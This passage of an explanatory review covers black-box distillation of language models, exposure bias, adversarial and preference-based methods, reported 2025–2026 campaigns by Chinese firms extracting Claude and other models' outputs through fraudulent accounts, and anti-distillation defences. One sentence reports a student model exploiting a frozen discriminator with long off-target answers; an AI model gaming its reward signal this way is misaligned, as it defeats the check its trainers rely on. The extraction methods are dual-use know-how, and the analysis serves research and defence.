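A student fine-tuned on a teacher's responses learns to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. If it has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not have, 63% of its responses will contain at least one such departure within 100 tokens. After a departure, the student is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias. Wang and colleagues define it as the student's average divergence from the teacher on text the student has begun, minus its average divergence on text the teacher has begun.

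Some departures are harmless, as the garden cases show, but one wrong sign early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong. A related problem, identified in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, is that text mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, so a small student has to put effort into learning both.

Exposure bias does not come from missing probabilities. A student trained on soft labels along the teacher's responses has it too. The usual remedy does need the teacher's probabilities, however. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and training lowers the divergence in the reverse direction:

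KL(p‖q) = average of log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) over responses y drawn from the student

This requires q(y | x), the teacher's probability for a response that the student wrote. The teacher's own text does not contain this probability, and a text-only interface does not return it, so sampled text cannot replace the teacher's probabilities here. Even when the probabilities are available, estimating this divergence from single sampled tokens is noisy enough to make training unstable, according to *KL for a KL* (2026).

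Researchers disagree about how much a competitor loses by training only on the teacher's sentences. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the source of the text while holding the rest of the training fixed. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own text and 73% with the teacher's. Training on the student's own text helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. Students in the main experiments had the teacher's full probabilities, but the broader conclusions held when sampled estimates replaced them.

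This result is hard to reconcile with the 17-point gain that Hong and colleagues found for on-policy training. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Piskorz and colleagues first trained each teacher specifically for its task, so neither refutes the other. Piskorz and colleagues ran the better-controlled test of exposure bias itself, and their result suggests that papers proposing a fix for it tend to overstate the problem.

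### Generative Adversarial Distillation

A text-only competitor can also train its student on the student's own responses without using the teacher to judge them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which uses a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, D(y), which should be higher for the teacher's responses than for the student's.

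1. Collect one teacher response to each prompt. Ye and colleagues collected about 200,000 from GPT-5-Chat.
2. Warm up for one pass over the data. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses, and train the discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student, to tell the two models' responses apart.
3. Have the student write eight responses to each prompt.
4. Score them with the discriminator. From each score, subtract the average of the eight and divide by their standard deviation.
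5. Use reinforcement learning to make the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely.
6. Train the discriminator on the new responses, so that it keeps up with the improved student, and return to step 3.

The discriminator's loss for a teacher response y_T and a student response y_S is −log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 for the teacher and 0.5 for the student give a loss of 0.20. Equal scores, which amount to a random guess, give a loss of 0.69.

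GAD uses the teacher only in the first step, so a competitor could also run it on transcripts it had bought. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained on 192,014 of the GPT-5-Chat responses that Ye and colleagues had released, without querying the teacher during training.

Ma and colleagues also explain why the score transfers the teacher's behaviour. They prove that an ideal discriminator's score is

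D(y) = log [q(y | x) / n(y | x)] + c

where n is the distribution of the student responses it trained against and c depends only on the prompt. If those responses come from the current student, n equals p. The average score over the student's responses is then −KL(p‖q) plus a constant, so raising the score lowers the very divergence that on-policy distillation with logits minimises. The discriminator reconstructs, from samples alone, the probability ratio that the interface withholds. A real discriminator only approximates this, since it is a finite network with limited examples.

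The approximation failed when Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator and kept training the student. After about 300 steps, the student learned to exploit the discriminator, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. Updating both networks prevented this. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up removed the gain over plain fine-tuning. With the warm-up and both networks updating, GAD received higher scores from GPT-4o than plain fine-tuning did for all five students they trained with GPT-5-Chat. A student fine-tuned on the text shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did, but scored lower.

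### What the 2026 variants change

In GAD, the discriminator trains only against the latest student, so it no longer trains on mistakes the student has stopped making, even if they could return. Ma and colleagues' own method addresses this by keeping a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher response and student response, and drawing half of every discriminator batch from the pool. The student still trains only on fresh responses.

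The paper's example has two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher writes them 80% and 20% of the time, and the current student 20% and 80%. A's ideal score is therefore log 16, or 2.77, higher than B's. If past students wrote each kind half the time, mixing their responses equally with the current student's cuts the gap to 2.01. A still scores higher, but one unusual batch now changes the reward less. With two students and three AI judges, the method beat GAD by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. In the one run analysed in detail, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times under GAD.

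Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a different flaw. The discriminator learns to rank the teacher above the student, but step 5 depends on differences among the student's own eight responses. For a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all eight responses get the same score, which leaves the student nothing to learn from. In a full GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups had nearly equal scores by the paper's measure. The researchers reduced this to below 2% by adding a term to the loss that keeps the scores spread out, then stretching the remaining differences before updating the student.

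Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, drop the discriminator altogether. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once, and each of its answers forms a pair with the teacher's. After a short warm-up on the teacher's text, the student trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one:

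loss = −log σ(β log [p(y_T) / p₀(y_T)] − β log [p(y_S) / p₀(y_S)])

Here p₀ is the student after the warm-up, and β controls how far training may move the student from p₀. The first term rewards imitating the teacher, and the second penalises the student's earlier behaviour. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 40 for GAD.

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, though Chen and colleagues took the GAD scores from the original paper instead of rerunning GAD. Using another model's bad answers as the rejected answers, instead of the student's own, lowered scores by 1 to 2 points. Replacing the rejected answers with newer ones from the student partway through training also made the student worse, apparently because the newer answers were no longer clearly inferior to the teacher's.

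SODA assumes that the teacher's answer is always better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for larger students, such as those with 72 billion parameters. They designed SODA for compact students, so it may do little for a company whose own model is already nearly as capable as the teacher.

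## How much capability students have gained from text

Researchers can measure what a student gains from a teacher's text by testing the student before and after training, or against a similar model trained without the teacher. Nobody outside the companies involved can do this for the large copying campaigns that AI providers have reported since 2025. The public evidence on those campaigns is mostly about how much text the copiers collected.

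### The imitators of 2023

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford built one of the first well-known imitators, described in *Alpaca* (2023). They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions and responses, starting from 175 human-written examples, and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result. Generating the text cost less than $500, and training cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from the two models without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

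Chiang, Li and colleagues followed within weeks with *Vicuna* (2023). They collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, without querying ChatGPT themselves. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was more than 90% of ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers called this test "non-scientific", but many readers remembered only the 90% figure.

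Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On standard tests of knowledge and coding, however, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT. More imitation data barely helped and sometimes hurt, while a larger base model helped. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors.

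Students did improve on one factual benchmark when Gudibande and colleagues trained them on several thousand questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in its style. So text could transfer a narrow skill if the prompts concentrated on it. The negative result applies to broad chat data and the weak base models of early 2023, and the study came out before any provider sold a model that wrote long reasoning traces.

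### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, along with six smaller students. The students were existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples, with no further reinforcement learning. Around 600,000 of the examples were worked solutions with reasoning traces, from which DeepSeek had removed those with wrong answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

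The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
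| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME and 87% on the science and programming tests. These tests have definite answers, so a confident tone does not raise the score.

The last row is the most useful comparison. DeepSeek trained a Qwen 32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to practice problems. That model scored 25.6 points lower than the student on AIME. A company with that base model would have done much better by copying text than by using DeepSeek's early-2025 recipe for learning without a teacher, though a better recipe might have narrowed the difference.

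DeepSeek owned the teacher, though, so it had complete reasoning traces and could generate as many as it wanted. A competitor that buys access to a leading American model today gets at most a summary of the reasoning.

In a 2026 experiment using Hong and colleagues' ROPD, in which the teacher marks the student's attempts, the student closed 74% of the gap to the teacher's score on competition mathematics without any logits. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses closed 4%. The choice of text-only method can therefore matter more than anything the provider withholds, at least for a competitor that can keep calling the teacher.

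### What chat scores can show

Ye and colleagues made the best-known recent claim of near-parity with a commercial teacher. They used Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains a student against a discriminator, to distil GPT-5-Chat into five open models, and tested the students on 500 held-out chat prompts. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt, then rated that answer and the student's for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

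| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the text | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, so the largest student finished slightly ahead of its teacher, but it had started only 1.7 points behind. On another test set, the 80 questions written for Vicuna, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before any distillation and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. If two models score about the same on a test before training, a tie afterwards is very weak evidence of how much capability the student gained from the teacher.

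Ye and colleagues also ran the method with a much weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 46.9 to 49.6 with Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and to 50.3 with GPT-5-Chat, so the weaker teacher produced about four-fifths of the gain that GPT-5-Chat did. On two of the three other test sets, the weaker teacher produced the better student. Either GPT-5-Chat's greater ability did not transfer, or GPT-4o's scores for ordinary chat answers did not measure it. In both cases, the scores mostly reflect a way of answering that the student could have learned from many teachers.

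Longer answers may also have raised the 14B student's score, because the judge was told to reward detail. The student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439 under GAD, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. The results are slightly inflated too, because the researchers reported, for each student, the saved version that GPT-4o scored highest among those whose answers were not too long.

Human annotators also preferred the GAD students. In nearly every comparison with the original model or the one fine-tuned on text, the GAD student won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. This is evidence that GAD improves on plain fine-tuning. The annotators did not compare the students with GPT-5-Chat.

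Like the crowd workers of 2023, a model acting as judge can miss errors in subjects where it is weak. Everyday chat prompts also rarely require the abilities that make a leading model worth copying, such as working through a large codebase for hours. Testing whether a student has learned those abilities requires tasks with checkable results.

### What decides how much transfers

A student's performance depends heavily on its base model. DeepSeek's students all trained on the same examples, but the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9% of the AIME problems and the 32-billion one 72.6%. Gudibande and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with much weaker models. In the GAD experiments, however, the weakest student improved by 4.1 points and the strongest by only 2.1, since the strongest had less left to learn. A company that already has a good model will probably end up with the best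 copy, but less of that copy's ability will come from the teacher.

The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which still showed its traces at the time, and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning on those 1,000 raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 27% to 50%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples gave 37%, and using all 59,000 gave 53%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the model trained on the selected examples solved four more than the one trained on random examples and one fewer than the one trained on the full set. Still, a competitor clearly doesn't need millions of responses to draw out reasoning in a capable base model, though it may need far more than 1,000 to teach the model something it doesn't already partly know.

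Guha, Marten and colleagues studied the same question at a larger scale in *OpenThoughts* (2025). After more than 1,000 experiments on how to build the training set, they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples. It solved 53% of the AIME 2025 problems, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's own student of the same size. They also found that asking the teacher the same question many times was a good way to enlarge the training set, so a competitor with few prompts can partly compensate by collecting more answers to each one. The open model QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests, so the provider with the strongest model doesn't necessarily sell the most useful training text.

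Most of these gains came from text that included the teacher's reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises a comparison from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Students that learned coding and defensive security work from exact reasoning traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, with a little reinforcement learning afterwards in both cases.

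Reinforcement learning after distillation can add much more capability. DeepSeek did not use it on its students, but expected that it would have improved them substantially. Luo, Tan and colleagues confirmed this for the smallest student in *DeepScaleR* (2025). They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, without involving the teacher, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Some of a finished model's ability may therefore come from reinforcement learning that only became productive once the model had learned to reason from another model's text, and the contribution of each stage can't be determined from test scores.

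### The reported campaigns

Companies began accusing each other of large-scale copying well before they published numbers. In January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*).

Anthropic published the first detailed counts in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to US senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave still higher figures.

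| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
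| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The periods also differ too much in length to rank the companies by total. DeepSeek's July figure works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average of about 250,000, although Moonshot's total is larger.

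OpenAI and Google have described similar activity. In a February 2026 memorandum to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American companies' research and said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around access restrictions. OpenAI later disrupted a separate campaign, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that one operation had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain its reasoning. Based on the range of questions, Google thought the operators wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world but did not name them.

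### What an exchange count measures

Not every exchange (a request and its response) yields training data. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. In some earlier requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed the replies off as its own model's work. It saved at least some of those conversations for training, but Anthropic does not say what share.

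Even with a count of training examples, it would be hard to estimate how much capability a model had gained. At its peak, Alibaba's operation produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost four times the number of examples in the whole training set for DeepSeek's students. The 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than the 200,000 responses in the GAD experiments, where the largest student gained about two points on a chat score. Yet in the *s1* experiment, 1,000 well-chosen traces nearly doubled the mathematics score. What the copiers asked, how often they repeated themselves, and how good their own model already was could all matter more than the number of exchanges.

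Given these counts, a shortage of text is unlikely to have held these companies back. Anthropic also reports that distillation gave "significant uplift" in its own experiments on coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps), with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That would be the most relevant evidence, because it concerns Claude's text and the skills the copiers wanted. But Anthropic gives no scores, student sizes or training details, so outsiders can't judge how large the uplift was.

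The campaign Anthropic observed most completely was MiniMax's, which it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that MiniMax valued the newer model's text. Measuring what MiniMax gained from that text would require comparing its model with a version trained without Claude's responses.

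### Who was behind the campaigns

The evidence for who collected the text is stronger than the evidence for what they gained from it. Anthropic bases its February attributions on matching internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies saw on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and metadata from others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not released the underlying records, so others cannot check the matches.

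The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In its September report, Anthropic named all of these companies except StepFun, and also named Xiaomi and SenseTime.

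The agencies make a stronger claim than Anthropic about how important distillation is to these companies. They call it the core of the companies' development strategy and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. This evidence is weak, because a company can collect an enormous amount of text for one stage of training and still depend mainly on its own research, data and computing.

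The advisory's dates also need correcting or explaining. It lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later. But the original R1 came out in January 2025, so these three models cannot explain its performance, which made DeepSeek famous.

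### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reports.

The companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) acknowledge in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond in time even to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian says the industry widely uses distillation to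 compress models and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. His comments address Anthropic's motives and distillation in general, but not whether operators linked to Alibaba used thousands of false accounts.

Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, reports that DeepSeek's researchers answered questions about R1's training during *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper. They denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had trained on web pages that already contained AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the company Hugging Face, said he could not be certain the denial was true, but found it plausible because other laboratories had since reached high performance with reinforcement learning alone.

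His argument and DeepSeek's own 32B experiment are consistent. Reinforcement learning without a teacher can produce strong reasoning, especially in a very large model like R1, but a smaller model can learn to reason well faster by copying a teacher.

### How much of the rivals' progress distillation explains

Most outside analysts treat distillation as one of several reasons Chinese models are close to the American frontier. Just Security, a law and policy publication, puts them about seven months behind on average since 2023, and cites a Brookings Institution view that distillation "may partly explain" how they get so close with far less computing power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that regards adversarial distillation as a strategic vulnerability, concludes that China can remain "an even faster follower". That fits how distillation works, since text from an existing model can help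 a company catch up sooner, but a company that wants to lead needs some other source of improvement.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, presents the accusations alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The figures up to November 2025 are approximate readings from a chart.

| Date | American lead on the index |
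|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 points |
| January 2025 | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | About 9 points |
| 2026, Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3 | 5 points |

SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation and credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains. The timing also suggests that the known copying campaigns do not explain most of the convergence. The gap narrowed mostly before January 2025, but the US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". It then widened during 2025, while the alleged copying continued. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and Chinese companies could have trained on ChatGPT text from the open web.

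They fit 2026 better. Anthropic's largest counts come from that year, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which then came within five points of Fable 5. Even for K3, the index can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of Moonshot's other work. The clearest test would be to train K3 again without any American model's text and see how far its scores fall, but only Moonshot could do that.

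## Logit-based defences and why they fail against text-only training

Researchers designed many of the published defences against copying for image classifiers whose interfaces returned a probability for every class. According to *Isolation and Induction* (2023), most of these defences perturb the reported outputs to disrupt a copier's training. Some work very well against a copy trained on the reported probabilities. A competitor who trains only on text never uses those probabilities, so such a defence can affect the copy only if it also changes the words the original model releases.

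### Reporting less

A provider can withhold its probabilities, report only the largest few, or round them. Rounding (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to one decimal place gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). No value moves by more than 0.05, so a student model loses little by training on the rounded values. Rounding to whole numbers gives (1, 0, 0), which is a hard label, so rounding this coarsely amounts to withholding the probabilities.

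*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) found that passive defences such as truncating the reported information did not stop attackers from copying neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues had likewise copied much simpler models from labels alone in earlier attacks, though with up to 100 times as many queries.

Withholding scores also deprives honest customers of useful information. A hospital that sorts scans with a classifier may want to know whether the model assigned its answer a probability of 55% or 99%. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, therefore looked for scores that would remain partly informative to customers but mislead a student model trained on them.

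### Reporting misleading scores

Their method, Reverse Sigmoid, pushes high probabilities down and low ones up:

ŷⱼ = α (yⱼ − β [s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½])

Here yⱼ is the true probability of class j, ŷⱼ is the reported one, s is the sigmoid function and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The term in square brackets is positive when yⱼ is above ½ and negative when it is below. β sets the size of the change, γ sets its steepness, and α rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.5 and γ = 2, the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become (0.41, 0.33, 0.27). With β = 0.7, the second class would have a higher reported probability than the first, so a provider that wants to keep the same top class has to limit β.

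At suitable settings, two different true probabilities produce the same reported one, so a copier cannot simply run the formula backwards. Trying both possibilities for each of K classes would require checking up to 2ᴷ combinations per input.

Lee and colleagues trained students on the answers to 19,200 queries and measured how often each student chose the same class as the teacher.

| Task | Without the defence | With Reverse Sigmoid |
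|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 82% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 48% | 2% |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 62% | 37% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84% | 60% |

They then repeated the CIFAR-10 test with copiers who knew about the defence. Building the same formula into the student gave 10% agreement, a different training loss gave 18%, and a small network trained to undo the distortion gave 22%. Keeping only the top class gave 78%. A copier with an undefended teacher's probabilities reached the same agreement with 4,800 queries, so the defence mainly quadrupled the number of queries the label-only copier needed. The difference in queries was far larger on MNIST, where 300 images with probabilities gave 97% agreement and 19,200 images with labels gave 96%.

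Lee and colleagues expected this result. They note that the label-only attack works on any defence that preserves the teacher's top answer, and they aimed to leave the copier with no better attack.

Reverse Sigmoid applies one fixed formula to every input. Orekondy and colleagues' defence, also called prediction poisoning, instead looks for the false report that would mislead a student most on each particular input. Let g(y) be the gradient that a student gets from training on the probabilities y. The provider chooses its report ŷ to

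minimise cos(g(ŷ), g(y)), with ŷ no further than ε from y

This turns the student's update as far as possible from its correct direction. The parameter ε limits how far the reported probabilities may be from the true ones. The provider has no access to the student, so it has to compute the gradients on a substitute model.

Suppose the text so far is "The shop was", and the teacher gives "closed" a probability of 0.7, "open" 0.2 and "empty" 0.1. A student gives each word one-third. Its gradient on each logit is its own probability minus the target's, or (−0.37, +0.13, +0.23), so training raises "closed" and lowers the other two. If the provider reports (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) instead, the gradient becomes (−0.17, +0.23, −0.07). This is 55 degrees away from the original gradient, and training now also raises "empty", the teacher's least likely word, even though "closed" still has the highest reported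 probability. The actual defence uses the same idea but measures the angle over a network's parameters.

*Prediction Poisoning* reports that its defence remained effective for tens of thousands of queries and multiplied copiers' error rates by up to 85, with minimal impact on ordinary users. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the copier with the 85-fold increase must have had an error rate below 1.2% without the defence. Its task was therefore easy, and the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

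Logit-based defences can also change the teacher's top answer at strong settings. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which proposes a way to copy classifiers from labels alone, reports tests of prediction poisoning on a CIFAR-10 teacher with 91.56% accuracy. One setting left the accuracy unchanged and another lowered it to 89.45%.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, designed a defence for classifiers that never changes the top answer. They adapted it from antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models. For each input, a small proxy student estimates Δⱼ, the harm that a student would suffer from seeing more probability on class j. The provider multiplies these estimates by a strength λ, adds them to the logarithms of the true probabilities, and applies softmax. It sets λ separately for each input:

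λ = smallest value of (log pₜ − log pⱼ − m) / (Δⱼ − Δₜ) over the rivals j that are gaining on t

Here t is the top class and m is a safety margin of 0.05. The provider also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

With the earlier probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and harm estimates of (0, 1, 4), the second class would overtake the top class only if λ rose above about 1.2, but the third would do so just above 0.47. The provider therefore sets λ to 0.47 and reports about (0.415, 0.190, 0.395). The top class stays ahead by two percentage points, while the third class has almost four times its true probability.

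Students that trained on these reports became less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The teacher's accuracy did not change.

### Building the defence into the model

A provider can also train the model itself to give misleading soft labels. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call the result a "nasty teacher". They start with an ordinary trained network, keep it fixed, and train a second network of the same design to minimise

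H(y, p) − ω τ² KL(p_τ‖a_τ)

where y is the correct label, p is the nasty teacher's probability vector, and a is the ordinary network's. The subscript τ means that both networks use a softmax temperature of τ for this comparison. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards soft labels that differ from the ordinary network's. Because the first term holds the correct class in place, most of the difference goes into the wrong classes. A nasty teacher may give both "bird" and "dog" a substantial probability for the same picture.

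A nasty version of the ResNet-18 network classified 77.42% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 77.44% for the ordinary version. The table shows the accuracy of three students.

| Student | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 79.0% | 74.8% |

In all of Ma and colleagues' main tests, nasty teachers lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy, and every student did worse than it would have without a teacher. They concluded that distillation was no longer a practical way to copy such a model. But they tested no student that trained only on the teacher's top class, and the nasty ResNet-18's top class was correct as often as the ordinary one's. The students in the first column of the table trained on correct labels alone, and all of them beat their counterparts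 with a nasty teacher, which suggests that a student trained only on the top class would too.

*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) showed that even the misleading soft labels are usable. Its two methods improved learning from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, brought this line of work to language models. They leave the teacher's parameters alone and multiply its logits z by a learned matrix:

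z′ = (E + AB) z

E is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so training starts from the undefended teacher. A full matrix would need one entry for every pair of tokens, or ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. Fang and colleagues instead learn two thin matrices, A with 32 columns and B with 32 rows, which together have 6.4 million entries.

They train the matrix to minimise

H(y, p′) + λ cos(g, g′)

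where y is the correct next token, p′ is the teacher's new probability vector, and g and g′ are the gradients that a proxy student gets from the old and new logits. The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second turns the student's gradient away from its proper direction, as in prediction poisoning. By the end of training, the two gradients were about 102 degrees apart in one run.

Fang and colleagues derive this loss from information theory. They want to reduce I(X; Z | Y), the information that the logits Z give about the preceding text X beyond what the correct next token Y already gives. This quantity reaches zero when the logits contain nothing except the correct token, and they note that distillation on logits then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on labels. If their defence worked perfectly, a student would therefore learn as if it had only text.

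The defence did weaken students trained on the logits. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 50.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after standard logit distillation, but 44.0% with the defended logits. The same student scored 49.4% when trained only on the dataset's reference solutions. The defence also lowered the teacher's own accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, it lowered students' scores by 4.5 points on average, and by 8.8 points when the student was the model Fang and colleagues had used as the proxy.

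The test on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is closer to a competitor's situation because the undefended teacher generated the training text for the Qwen students.

| Qwen student | Teacher's text only | Text and true logits | Text and defended logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 52.6% | 55.3% | 54.0% |
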